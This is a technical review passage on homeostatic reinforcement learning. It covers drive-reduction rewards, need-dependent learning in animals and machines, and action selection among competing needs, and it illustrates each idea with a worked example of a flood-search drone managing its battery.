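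Yoshida and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, applied the idea to simulated agents that control their own limbs. They compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best. When the alternative is a plain penalty on drive and episodes don't end early, the proof shows that both rewards have the same best policy, so any advantage must come from easier learning. One plausible reason is that a fall in drive shows immediately whether the agent's last action helped, while a penalty on the level of drive is large for a needy agent whatever it does.

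The 2025 review describes how such agents learn to move their whole bodies without any reward for movement, because they have to reach food. It also lists versions that learn from camera images. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents can keep acquiring new behaviours when they learn only from bodily information and motivation. This approach is modelled on animals learning the skills they need to survive, but a drone doesn't recharge its battery by photographing people on rooftops.

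Evidence from physical robots is more limited. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues write that homeostatic reinforcement learning has proved robust enough to run in real-world systems. They cite a 2024 robot study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi but do not describe the robot's task or performance. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes an agent with a battery sensor, a location sensor and a detector for stations. A gap between its actual and desired battery level activates a drive called Survival, and reducing that drive produces the learning signal. The design also allows rewards unrelated to any drive, which a working robot would need for its job.

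In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy on a real four-legged robot. They gave the policy readings of motor heat and added rewards intended to keep the motors from exceeding a limit. This is good evidence that a robot can learn with an internal state variable as an input, but it doesn't test drive reduction, because the aim was to stay below a limit, not return to a set point.

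### Who chooses the set point

A designer still has to choose the drone's set point of 80%, the variables it should regulate and the shape of its drive, although Yoshida and colleagues present the approach as a way for agents to learn without "an externally defined reward system outside the agent's body". The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) states that designers can use any measure of distance from the set point.

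These choices have large effects. With the squared deficit and γ = 0.98, a drone at 30% charge has a drive of 2,500, so the level penalty implicit in its reward is 0.02 × 2,500 = 50 points a step. A photograph of a stranded person earns 10 points. The drone would do better to stay by its charger unless it could photograph five people on every step. The designer could divide the drive by 1,000, which lowers the penalty to 0.05 points a step, but choosing that divisor is as much a human judgement as setting any ordinary reward. The units matter too, because the formula adds percentage points of charge to degrees of heat as if they were the same unit.

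For animals, Keramati and Gutkin have a reply. They treat the set points and exponents as parameters that evolution adjusts. They also link the drive to how often a species is found in each internal state:

p(H) ∝ exp(−D(H))

On this reading, the set point is the most common state, and the drive measures how unusual the present state is. An engineer could use the same method to estimate a drive from the records of drones that returned safely. Someone would still have to decide which flights counted as successes, and a drive estimated from a fleet that had always flown cautiously would make new drones cautious too.

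A more modest defence is that the designer has less to specify. A few set points replace a separate reward for every dock, battery pack and cooling spot, and the agent works out which places help. If a dock moves, the reward rule stays the same. The hardware also narrows the choice of some set points, since a motor overheats at a known temperature. This defence seems right, but it only shows that drive reduction is a compact way for people to write a reward, not that it spares them from writing one.

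This definition also covers only part of a working drone's purpose. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards that meet a bodily need, and that extending it to rewards such as company or novelty remains a challenge. Others have proposed treating goals such as savings targets as set points. A designer could likewise count the streets still to be searched as a deficit, so that finishing each street reduced the drive. The drone would then have a reason to leave its dock, but the designer would again have to decide how many streets are worth a point of charge.

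Even a carefully chosen set point can move if the designer adds other rewards. One of the reviewers for eLife, the journal that published the 2014 paper, objected that obesity and drug-taking plainly violate homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin's paper models overeating by adding a fixed bonus T for very tasty food. With the squared deficit, the reward becomes:

r = 2cu − c² + T = 2c(u + T/2c) − c²

When each intake of size c earns a fixed bonus T, the agent behaves as if its deficit were larger by T/2c. In one simulation, agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, while those with tastier food of the same nutritional content settled above it. Similarly, a drone that received a bonus of 100 for each ten-point recharge would act as if its set point were 85% instead of 80%. A designer might add that bonus just to help the drone learn where the dock is, but a shaping term would do this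 without moving the set point.

The agent could also adjust its own set point with experience, so the designer would have one less number to choose. Keramati and Gutkin consider this kind of adjustment in animals and suggest that it might explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity.

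## Letting need control how much is learned and kept

A designer can leave the reward unchanged and use the agent's need to set how strongly it learns from the reward, or whether it keeps what it has learned. Animals seem to adjust both, since forming a memory uses energy that a starving animal may not have. Some machines already learn only when they have spare power.

### Scaling the reward, the error or the learning rate

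Suppose the flood drone rates a street at 5, but the street always yields a reward of 10 and no later reward follows. The learning rate is 0.1. The table shows what happens if need doubles one quantity in the update.

| What need doubles | Size of the first update | Rating after one visit | Rating after many visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × (10 − 5) | 5.5 | 10 |
| The reward | 0.1 × (20 − 5) | 6.5 | 20 |
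| The error | 0.1 × 2 × (10 − 5) | 6.0 | 10 |
| The learning rate | 0.2 × (10 − 5) | 6.0 | 10 |

Doubling the reward gives the biggest first step, but only because it raises the final rating to 20. Each visit still closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so ten visits close 65% of the original gap. Doubling the error or the learning rate closes 89% in ten visits and keeps the final rating at 10, which is still correct when the need passes. A rating that has climbed to 20 then has to fall back to 10. The penalty in Shan and colleagues' gate has the same drawback because it also changes the final rating.

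If the reward varies from visit to visit, faster learning also makes the settled rating noisier. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the rating's variance.

In this simple rule, scaling the error has the same effect as scaling the learning rate. The two differ once another part of the agent uses the error. Many neural networks train with Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent steps. If need doubles every error for a long time, Adam cancels most of the doubling, whereas doubling the learning rate still doubles the step. Shan and colleagues' agents also use the size of the error to decide how much to trust each table.

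### Motivation in the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help an animal select actions and learn from their results. The chemical messenger dopamine affects both jobs. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, built a model in which need affects both as well. Motivation, m, is the desired level of a resource minus its current level:

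m = S* − S

Food of size r then has a utility, or benefit to the animal, of roughly mr. The animal stores an estimate V of the food's size and so expects a utility of mV. Its error and its update are:

δ = mr − mV = m(r − V)

new V = V + αmδ

Motivation appears in the update twice, once inside the error and once outside it, so the animal learns at a rate proportional to m². An animal at m = 2 learns a hundred times faster than one at m = 0.2, but both end with V = r. Need therefore changes how fast the animal learns without changing the value it finally stores. When the animal chooses, it multiplies V by its present motivation, so the same stored number gives different values in different states.

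The main evidence comes from an experiment by Cone and colleagues, who recorded dopamine responses in animals that received a cue and then an infusion of salt. Some animals were short of sodium during training or testing, and others were in balance. If dopamine signals the temporal-difference error, as the standard theory holds, the responses should be the same in every group. Van Swieten and Bogacz's rule gives the figures below if V starts at zero and the other settings are theirs: m = 2 for depleted animals, m = 0.2 for balanced ones, r = 0.5, α = 0.1 and 50 training trials.

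| State in training | State in testing | Response to the cue | Response to the salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | Depleted | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Depleted | Balanced | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Balanced | Depleted | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 0.02 | 0.08 |

This matches the recordings well. Animals depleted throughout responded to the cue. Those trained in balance and then depleted responded to the salt itself, as untrained animals do, and animals tested in balance hardly responded to either. The update in the paper's methods section omits the second m. That version would give the animals trained in balance and then depleted 0.64 for the cue and 0.36 for the salt, the reverse of the recorded pattern, so the simulations probably used the full rule.

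The estimate mr ignores the possibility of having too much. The exact utility is:

U = mr − r²/2

This utility is half of Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward for a squared deficit. With r = 0.5, salt has a utility of −0.025 at m = 0.2 and 0.875 at m = 2, so it changes from mildly unpleasant to strongly attractive. Berridge and Schulkin had found such a reversal in animals that learned about a salt cue while their sodium was in balance. The first time the animals were short of sodium, their intake of the salt cue rose sharply, but their intake of a fructose cue did not.

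Van Swieten and Bogacz propose that the basal ganglia store the two parts of the utility separately. "Go" neurons, which promote an action, have a connection strength G, and "Nogo" neurons, which hold it back, have a strength N. A dopamine level D between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them:

T = DG − (1 − D)N, where D = m/(1 + m)

T is the resulting drive to act. Dividing it by 1 − D gives mG − N, which equals the utility when G = r and N = r²/2.

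A drone could use the same method. For a dock that supplies ten points of charge, it would store 10 and 50. At a deficit of 20 the dock is worth 20 × 10 − 50 = 150, and at a deficit of 3 it is worth −20. The table therefore needs only two numbers for the dock, rather than a separate entry for each level of charge. In simulation, this model learned in far fewer trials than an ordinary table that divided motivation into 4 or 10 levels. It has an advantage because the designer has already specified how utility depends on need, and it would do badly if that relationship were wrong. A real charger, for instance, may supply 60 points on one visit and 5 on the next, so there is no single r to learn.

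An animal that always learns at the same level of need also can't tell the two strengths apart. At m = 2, food of size 1 has a utility of 1.5. The correct strengths, G = 1 and N = 0.5, predict this exactly, but so do G = 0.75 and N = 0. At m = 0.2 the correct pair gives −0.3 and the other gives +0.15, so an animal with the wrong pair would keep eating when it should stop. If both strengths start at 0.1 and can't go below zero, learning ends at the wrong pair. Van Swieten and Bogacz use this effect to explain why animals go on preferring options they first met while hungry. When motivation varied from trial to trial, the simulated animals learned the correct pair.

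The fits are less impressive than they look, because van Swieten and Bogacz chose the motivation levels by hand and built the model after all of these experiments. They also assume, without explaining how, that neurons can separate dopamine's signal about need from its signal about error. But experimenters could test the model's prediction that drugs acting on Nogo neurons should change how much an animal eats from a large portion mainly when the animal is nearly full.

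### A network that adjusts its own learning rate

Internal states other than stored energy can also control learning. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built an image classifier whose answers can change its learning rate. It sorted handwritten digits in one task and small pictures of clothing in another. In the digit task, the digits 5 to 9 acted as stimulants that raised the learning rate, and 0 to 4 acted as sedatives that lowered it.

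The learning rate starts at 0.005 and changes in steps of 0.0005. At intervals, such as every 100 images, the program uses the network's label for the current image to determine whether the rate would go up or down. It then trains two copies of the network on the last 100 images, one at the new rate and one at the old rate. If the copy trained at the new rate classifies those images better, the program adopts that rate.

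Man and colleagues made the task harder by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen classes, so that, for example, every 0 was labelled "nine" and every 9 "zero". A network that had learned the old labels had to unlearn them. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The self-adjusting network was only marginally less accurate with up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-adjusting one kept improving. These results are averages over 20 runs.

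In another test, calm periods alternated with stormy ones. The self-adjusting network raised its rate quickly in a storm but hardly lowered it afterwards, which probably made it less accurate in the calm periods.

Man and colleagues attribute these results to the network's vulnerability. They argue that a network that misreads a digit may misjudge what the digit will do to it, so it has a stake in reading correctly. Their pseudocode doesn't support this, because the direction of the change in learning rate depends only on the label the network predicts, not on the true digit. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the program tests a higher rate instead of a lower one and still adopts it only if it helps. The digits therefore provide little more than a random choice between raising and lowering the rate, and the benefit comes from trying out learning rates on recent data.

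A higher constant learning rate might also have coped with the swaps, but the experiment didn't test one. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their method with Adam, because they argued that methods that accumulate past corrections don't suit labels that keep changing. Training two copies on every batch of 100 images roughly triples the computation, which is a drawback for a machine that is short of power. Later research on self-regulating networks, including *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), cites the experiment.

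A more general proposal comes from Diego Candia-Rivera's review *Interoceptive machine framework*, which sets four requirements for a machine that regulates itself. It must estimate its own internal state, keep that state within bounds, let its uncertainty adjust things such as its learning rate, and change its subgoals when its condition changes. A battery gauge that only reports to an operator wouldn't count. The review gives each internal state variable a preferred range instead of a single set point, and subtracts a cost for leaving that range:

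r = task reward − λ × cost

A drone with a preferred battery range of 30% to 90% would receive no penalty at 50% charge and a growing penalty as its charge fell below 30%. Because the penalty is subtracted from the task reward, a large enough reward can still outweigh it. If the weighted penalty is 5 and a photograph is worth 10, taking the photograph still gives the drone a net gain of 5. Candia-Rivera suggests that the penalty may stop success at the task from making up for serious internal trouble, but for that the designer would need a penalty that outgrows any possible reward, or a hard limit.

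### Starving flies and expensive memories

Learning can shorten some animals' lives by hours. In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* (2013), Plaçais and Preat reported that starving fruit flies stop forming one kind of long-term memory.

Flies can learn to avoid an odour that comes with electric shocks. If they rest between training sessions, they form a long-term memory, which requires their brains to build new proteins. Training without rests produces a memory that takes less energy to form and needs no new proteins, but fades sooner. Plaçais and Preat trained fed flies and flies that had gone without food for about 21 hours, with rests between sessions, and tested them a day later. A drug that blocks protein production weakened the memory of fed flies but had no effect on starved ones. A drug that disrupts the lower-energy memory weakened the memory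 of starved flies but had no effect on fed ones. The starved flies had still learned to avoid the odour, but had formed the lower-energy type of memory.

The switch depends on two pairs of dopamine neurons. In fed flies, their activity rose and fell in slow waves after training with rests between sessions, and this allowed the long-term memory to form. In starved flies, the waves were largely missing.

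To test whether the shutdown helps flies survive, Plaçais and Preat bred flies in which warmth activated these neurons and one neighbouring pair. Warming starved flies for a minute after each training session restored their long-term memory but shortened their survival without food or water by about 30%. Warming did not shorten the lives of untrained flies or flies given the odours and shocks separately, so the harm came from forming the memory rather than from the heat or the extra brain activity.

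This is strong evidence that the memory uses energy the fly needs, but weaker evidence that shutting it down is the best policy, because remembering couldn't benefit a fly in the test. In the wild, an odour that signals danger may come back, and a fly that has forgotten it could die as a result.

Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024), in *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, put both risks into one simulation. With M as the fly's energy reserve, from 0 to 1, its daily risk of dying from lack of energy is:

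h = exp(−3.9M)

This risk is about 2% at a full reserve and 14% at half. Each day the fly also meets an odour, and approaching it carries a further risk of death. Short-lived memories use no energy but mostly fade within a day, while lasting ones use energy in proportion to how much the fly learns. With a half-full reserve and a 20% risk from the odour, flies that used only short-lived memory lived 5.6 days on average, and those that used only lasting memory lived 4.4. With a large enough reserve, lasting memory was the better choice.

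The best strategy switched between the two. It stored a lasting memory whenever:

1.01M + 1.76 × (size of the error) > 1

A fly with an error of 0.1 would need a reserve of at least 82%, but with an error of 0.2 it would need only 64%. The rule therefore saves energy for more surprising events. Flies that used it lived longer than flies with either kind of memory alone at every level of danger Jiang and colleagues tried. However, the researchers had to assume the curve that links energy to risk, because they knew of no experiment that had measured it.

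The model wrongly predicts that a well-fed fly will store memories of food more readily than a hungry one. Real flies form lasting memories of food only when they are hungry. Plaçais and Preat suggest that a fly that has just found food can spare the energy to form them.

Hunger's effect on memory also depends on how long the animal has fasted and when its memory is tested. National Geographic's *Starving Flies Must Shut Down Long-Term Memories or Die* describes experiments by Yukinori Hirano and colleagues in which fasting for less than 16 hours improved long-term memory, and only longer fasts shut it down. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* (Meschi, Duquenoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that flies starved for 24 hours were slightly better than fed flies at avoiding an odour paired with shock immediately after training.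 The advantage remained three hours later but was gone the next day. Hunger can strengthen an update and still stop the animal from keeping it, which a single need-dependent learning rate couldn't reproduce.

Even the form of memory that uses less energy needs fuel. *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory* (Silva, Mantha and colleagues, 2022) showed that starved flies power it with ketone bodies, which neighbouring support cells make from their own fat. Blocking this supply damaged memory in starved flies but not in fed ones.

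Learning can also change how the animal senses its own condition. Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026), in *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*, found that training with rest between sessions makes sugar-sensing neurons in a well-fed fly behave as if it had fasted. The fly then eats more sugar, which triggers storage of the memory. ESPCI Paris (2026) cautions in *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* that the result doesn't apply directly to people. For an engineer, the fly's sugar sensor is an example of a gauge that becomes inaccurate because another process is using it.

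### Machines that learn only when they have power

A drone's motors use far more energy than its processor, so skipping a learning update in flight saves little. But on a phone or a small sensor, training can be one of the device's largest uses of energy.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a system in which phones jointly train a shared model without uploading their users' data. A server sends out the model, each phone trains it on local data, and the server averages the changes. A phone takes part only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi. Need therefore controls whether a phone produces an update, not the size of that update. Android's job scheduler lets any app set the same three conditions for its background work.

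Some sensors have no battery and run on energy from sunlight, radio waves or vibration, so they can lose power many times a day. Lee and colleagues, in *Intermittent Learning* (2019), wrote software that plans which step such a device should take next with the energy it has, and discards examples that would teach it little. They built three devices, which learned about air quality, the presence of people and vibration. The software cut the number of training examples by up to half and raised energy efficiency by up to 100%, compared with systems that didn't make these choices. Devices like these are still mostly research prototypes. It is more common to train a model on a larger computer and use the sensor only to run it.

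All of these gates affect which experiences the machine learns from. In the earlier example, a street earned the drone 6 on low-charge visits and 2 on full-charge ones, for an average of 4. If the drone learns from every full-charge visit but only one in five low-charge visits, its estimate settles around (0.2 × 6 + 2)/1.2, or about 2.7. Giving each low-charge update five times the weight brings the average back to 4 but makes the estimate noisier. Weighting can't correct the estimate if the drone never learns at low charge, since there are no low-charge updates to weight.

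Gating by surprise can distort an estimate even more. If a street yields 10 on one visit in ten and nothing on the others, its true average is 1. A drone that starts with a rating of 0 and stores only errors larger than 5 will learn from each success and ignore the empty visits until its rating reaches about 5. An empty visit counts as a surprise and pulls the rating back down only when the rating is above that level. Jiang and colleagues' simulated flies partly avoid this because they also keep the smaller lessons in the memory that fades.

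A phone that trains at night can use data it stored during the day, so it doesn't have to miss what happened while it was unplugged. The bias comes instead from which phones take part. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection, so their phones would seldom contribute. As a safeguard, Google tested each trained model on live users before releasing it. Bonawitz and colleagues had seen no harm from the bias by then, but warned that this would depend on the application and the population.

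Like the phones, a drone can record what happens in flight and learn from it at the dock. This saves energy when charge is low without losing the data from low-charge visits. The log has to include the charge at each step, or the drone can't tell later that the street earned 6 because the drone was flying slowly. A batteryless sensor often can't do this because it may not have the power to take the measurement. One that runs on sunlight will learn mostly about daytime air, however well it chooses among its examples.

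## Letting need control which action is chosen

A change in what a drone learns can take many flights to affect its behaviour, but a drone that is about to run flat has to change its next action. Need can change that action directly, without new learning. Shan and colleagues' temperature rule does this, but it only strengthens the preference for whichever action is already rated highest. For a gate to make the dock more attractive at low charge, charging must be rated separately from everything else.

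### Actions that lag behind need

Animals don't always adjust to a new need at once. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence to get a food pellet. The experimenters then fed half of the rats until they were full and tested all of them without any pellets. The full rats performed the first action as often as the hungry ones, but performed the second, the last step before the food, much less often.

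Another group ate a few pellets while full before the test, with no chance to work for them. These rats cut back on the first action too. Being full reduced the first action only after the rats had learned what a pellet was worth to them when full.

Dayan and Balleine (2002) concluded in *Reward, motivation, and reinforcement learning* that models of learning can't use a single fixed set of weights to turn cues into values, because learned responses to cues depend directly on whether the animal is hungry. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) quote the passage in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Goal-directed actions, which an animal performs because it expects a particular outcome, also depend on need, but often adjust only after the animal has tried that outcome in its new state.

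The effect of need on habits is less clear. Rats that have practised an action for a long time often keep performing it for food they no longer want, and psychologists use this persistence to identify a habit. Dayan proposes that cues come to control a habit, making it sensitive to need again, but notes that experiments haven't settled the question.

The flood drone's table behaves like a habit that doesn't adjust when needs change. Its rating of 5.12 for moving right combines the value of photographs and the value of charge in one number, so a gate can't raise the charge part alone as the battery drains.

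### A factor for the body's present state

Zhang and colleagues model *incentive salience*, the pull that makes a cue attractive, which they distinguish from the pleasure of the reward itself. The idea that this pull depends on the body's present state is older. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. The model adds a factor κ for that state (not the temperature, which has the same symbol in this report):

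pull = κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to expect with the cue, and V(s′) is the learned value of whatever comes next. When the animal's state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Hunger raises κ for food cues but not for water or salt cues. The stored values don't change, so the old pull returns when the need passes.

Multiplying can't turn a bad cue into a good one. In the simulations, the value of a cue for very salty water settles at about −1.3. With κ = 5, multiplication gives −6.5, so an animal short of salt would avoid the cue even more. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a second version for such cases:

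pull = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the cue's value rises from −1.3 to 0.3 and the animal approaches it. A negative multiplier would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the ranking too. Three foods worth 3, 2 and 1 would become −3, −2 and −1, so the favourite would rank last. Subtracting 4 from each gives −1, −2 and −3, which keeps the favourite first.

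In both versions κ acts only on the reward directly ahead. Zhang and colleagues report an experiment in which rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Amphetamine, which activates the brain's dopamine system, strengthened the response of certain neurons mainly to the second cue, the one nearest the sugar. This result fits the model, but scaling only the next reward would be a poor design for a drone. Suppose a dock is worth 10, γ is 0.9 and κ is 3 when the drone needs to charge. One move from the dock, the need raises the value of moving toward it from 10 to 30. At 19 moves, that value is 1.5 with or without the need. A designer would do better to multiply the whole value by κ, which gives 4.5 at that distance. That works only if the table contains only the value of charging, so each resource needs its own table.

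In the model, an animal can also want something without expecting to enjoy it, which Zhang and colleagues use to explain why people with addictions pursue drugs they would rather avoid. A drone with a battery gauge stuck at 5% would similarly keep returning to the dock even when its battery was full.

### A lever that rats had learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a new need could reverse a learned dislike before the animal could relearn. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever, with its own sound, came before a squirt of water, three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. Another came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against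 the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day, which these rats had never experienced, and presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever stayed the same, and they still ignored the third lever.

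The salt lever's value depended on the rats' state. None of them had tasted the salt water in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that it was now pleasant. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

Drive reduction can explain why salt is rewarding to a rat that lacks it, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models the dopamine response to salt in this way. But an agent that stored only the rewards it had received would still have avoided the lever. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste and reassessed how appealing that taste was now that they lacked salt.

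The result has limits. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive. They also contrast their result with earlier experiments in which salt-starved rats did not repeat actions that had produced salt until they had tasted salt again. Salt may also be a special case because, according to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, it is the only known food that changes from punishment to reward with the state of the body.

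An engineer can use this idea without modelling the rat. The drone can store what a place supplies and calculate the place's value when it chooses, as with van Swieten and Bogacz's two stored numbers for a dock.

### When several needs compete

A need and an opportunity can combine in more than one way. If the drone adds them, a full drone hovering over a dock (need 0, opportunity 1) scores 1 for charging, while a nearly flat drone with no dock in sight (need 0.9, opportunity 0) scores only 0.9. If it multiplies them, both score 0, so the nearly flat drone doesn't even look for a dock. Gershenson and González, in *Dynamic Adjustment of the Motivation Degree in an Action Selection Mechanism*, use a mixture. With its connection weights set to 1 and a separate drive signal left out, the score is:

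score = need × (α + opportunity)

With α at 0.7, the full drone scores 0 and the nearly flat one scores 0.63, enough to start a search. Their program adjusts α with experience, raising it when need is strong but there is no opportunity to meet it, and lowering it when there are opportunities but no need. They placed two equally hungry simulated animals in separate worlds, one with plenty of food and one with none. α rose to its maximum in the world without food and fell to its minimum in the other.

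When an agent has several needs, the simplest rule is to serve the strongest. This ignores the extra benefit of options that help with more than one. Suppose the drone's need for charge is 0.5 and its need to upload photographs is 0.6. A dock supplies 10 points of charge, a radio mast clears 10 points of memory, and a support van does 6 of each. If the drone serves only its strongest need, it goes to the mast. If it adds up the benefits of each option, weighted by need, the dock scores 5, the mast 6 and the van 6.6, so it goes to the van.

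A third approach gives each need its own learner. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that had to keep several internal variables near their set points. Some agents had a single network that learned from one combined reward. Others had a separate network for each need and chose the move with the highest total rating across the networks. The agents with separate networks coped better with a changing world and with a growing number of needs. They also explored without built-in random moves, because unmet needs kept leading them to try something else.

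Adding up ratings can go wrong if each learner's ratings are calculated as if it will control every later move. Suppose a dock, a mast and a cooling pad are each one move from the drone, in different directions, and each is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, flying to the dock scores 10 for charge plus 8.1 for each of the other two, which are then two moves away, for a total of 26.2. Hovering scores 9 for each of the three, or 27. The drone therefore hovers, and since its position hasn't changed, it hovers again. The designer can fix this by updating each learner from the move the drone actually makes next. The ratings for hovering then fall, because hovering never leads to a reward.

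### Switching back and forth near a tie

An agent that always serves its strongest need can also switch so often that it satisfies none of its needs. Suppose a drone charges at a dock and uploads data at a mast four moves away. Its need for charge and its need to upload both run from 0 to 100, and each rises by 1 per step because hovering uses power and the camera is always running. A step at the dock lowers the need for charge by 5 instead, and a step at the mast does the same for the need to upload. The drone starts at the dock with a charge need of 52 and an upload need of 50.

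One step of charging brings the charge need to 47, below the upload need of 51, so the drone leaves for the mast. After one step there, it turns back. A persistence rule prevents this switching by keeping the drone at its task until the other need exceeds the current one by at least 20 points. The table gives the charge need first and the upload need second.

| Moment | Strongest need wins | With a 20-point margin |
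|---|---|---|
| Starts at the dock | 52, 50 | 52, 50 |
| Leaves the dock | 47, 51 | 32, 54 |
| Reaches the mast | 51, 55 | 36, 58 |
| Leaves the mast | 52, 50 | 43, 23 |
| Returns to the dock | 56, 54 | 47, 27 |

Without the margin, the drone spends eight of every ten steps in transit, and both needs rise by 4 on each round trip. The battery is flat after 120 steps, even though the drone has visited the dock a dozen times. With the margin, the first round trip takes 19 steps and both needs fall.

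The right margin depends on the distance between the stations. Here, each stop has to last more than two steps for the drone to make progress, which requires a margin of more than about 6 points. If the stations were twice as far apart, the margin would have to double. A very large margin is also risky because the neglected need could reach 100 while the drone waits, so the rule should also let a need interrupt when it rises above, say, 90.

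Discounting can make the drone persist with a task without a separate rule. Suppose the drone multiplies each need by 0.9 for every move it must make to reach the place that serves that need. At the dock, the mast's score is 66% of the upload need, so the drone stays there for four steps instead of one. As it flies towards the mast, the mast's score grows and the dock's shrinks, which keeps it on course. Over repeated trips, both needs settle below 20.

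### Two agents with drives of their own

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, in *Hedonic Value*, published in 2013, let an agent learn how to balance its needs. Their simulated agent had drives for hunger, fatigue and curiosity, which it could satisfy by eating, resting or interacting with objects. Small neural networks received the strength of each drive and the actions that nearby objects allowed. Need also entered the reward. For a single drive, and leaving aside a factor for how often the agent meets objects, the formula reduces to:

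r = (old drive − new drive)/new drive

Reducing the drive from 0.8 to 0.7 earns a reward of about 0.14, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 1. The same meal is therefore worth seven times as much to a nearly full agent as to a hungry one. This is the opposite of Keramati and Gutkin's rule, and of the behaviour of hungry animals that Cos and colleagues cite as their inspiration.

The agent learned different strategies in different worlds. Where every object allowed all three actions, its choices matched a "strongest drive first" rule 72% of the time, even though it chose at random on a fifth of its turns. In a world with somewhat fewer options, the figure was about 65%. Where each object allowed only one action, the agent mostly took the action the nearest object allowed. It needed an average of 11, 18 and 26 actions in the three worlds, respectively, to bring all its drives into the comfortable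 range.

The apparent contradiction with Gershenson and González, whose agent paid more attention to need when food was scarce, comes from the agents' different situations. Gershenson and González's hungry agent had no food in view, so it could only search. Cos and colleagues' agent chose only after it had met an object, and if it passed that object up, it had to wait for the next one. A drone might reasonably search for a dock when it needs one, and also use a mast it happens to pass if masts are rare.

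The experiment doesn't show that the need-dependent reward made the agent adaptable. Cos and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed reward would adapt more slowly, but they report no run with one, and their agent could also have adapted because its networks received the drives as inputs. They write that the factor for meeting objects magnifies reward tenfold in the poorest world, but the printed formula gives a factor of 0.91 there and 0.53 in the richest, less than a twofold difference. Whichever figure is right, multiplying every reward in a world by the same number can't change which policy is best there.

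In the MADbot system, drives produce new goals instead of choosing single moves. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* illustrates this with a Mars rover that has drives for saving energy, gathering data, sending data and keeping track of its position. Each drive monitors a quantity such as battery charge, and when that quantity crosses a threshold, the system creates a goal and gives it to a planning program. The rover can therefore keep working when it has no instructions from Earth.

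In the example, the rover starts with 100 units of charge and creates a goal to recharge once it has fewer than 40. It checks its charge after each action, and one drive takes it from 40 to 30. It would then need 10 units to reach the nearest charger. But the planner has no information about battery use, and Coddington reports that it often puts a new goal at the end of the plan. If the rover first finished its remaining task, a drive and a photograph, it would have 15 units left and would need 20 to get back to that charger.

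Coddington also tried building the limits into the planner's description of each action, so that no plan could break them. Only one of three planners then found a plan for the full problem, and that plan contained redundant steps. When she removed one of the two chargers, that planner failed too. She suggests a compromise in which the planner handles energy and position, since running out of energy would disable the rover, while drives create the goals for gathering and sending data. She warns that the system must not replan at every small change, because that would bring back the switching problem. She leaves the choice between competing goals for future work.

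### "Return to the dock below 20%"

A simpler option is to have the drone return to the dock whenever its battery falls below 20%. This rule also needs a charge level for leaving the dock, such as 80%, or the drone will leave again as soon as it is back at 20%. A fixed 20% also ignores the distance to the dock, so a better threshold is the one the hard limit uses, which is the charge needed to get home plus a reserve.

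Even the improved rule can waste a trip. Suppose each move uses 1% of the battery and the reserve is 10%. A drone passes over its dock with 35% charge on the way to a street 25 cells further on. It has to turn back after 12 cells and arrives at the dock 24 moves later without having reached the street. A drone that weighed need against nearness might have stopped to charge, but a drone with a second simple rule, which checked before setting out whether it had enough charge for the whole trip, would also have stopped.

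For one battery and one dock, then, a couple of simple rules are enough, and an engineer can check them by hand. Weighing needs against each other becomes more useful as the number of needs grows, because a designer who sets priorities by hand has 6 pairs to consider with four needs and 45 with ten. It is also more useful when docks and masts are unpredictable, since the best order then depends on what the drone encounters. A threshold treats 21% and 80% charge alike, so it can't help a drone decide whether another photograph is worth arriving home with 12% instead of 17%.

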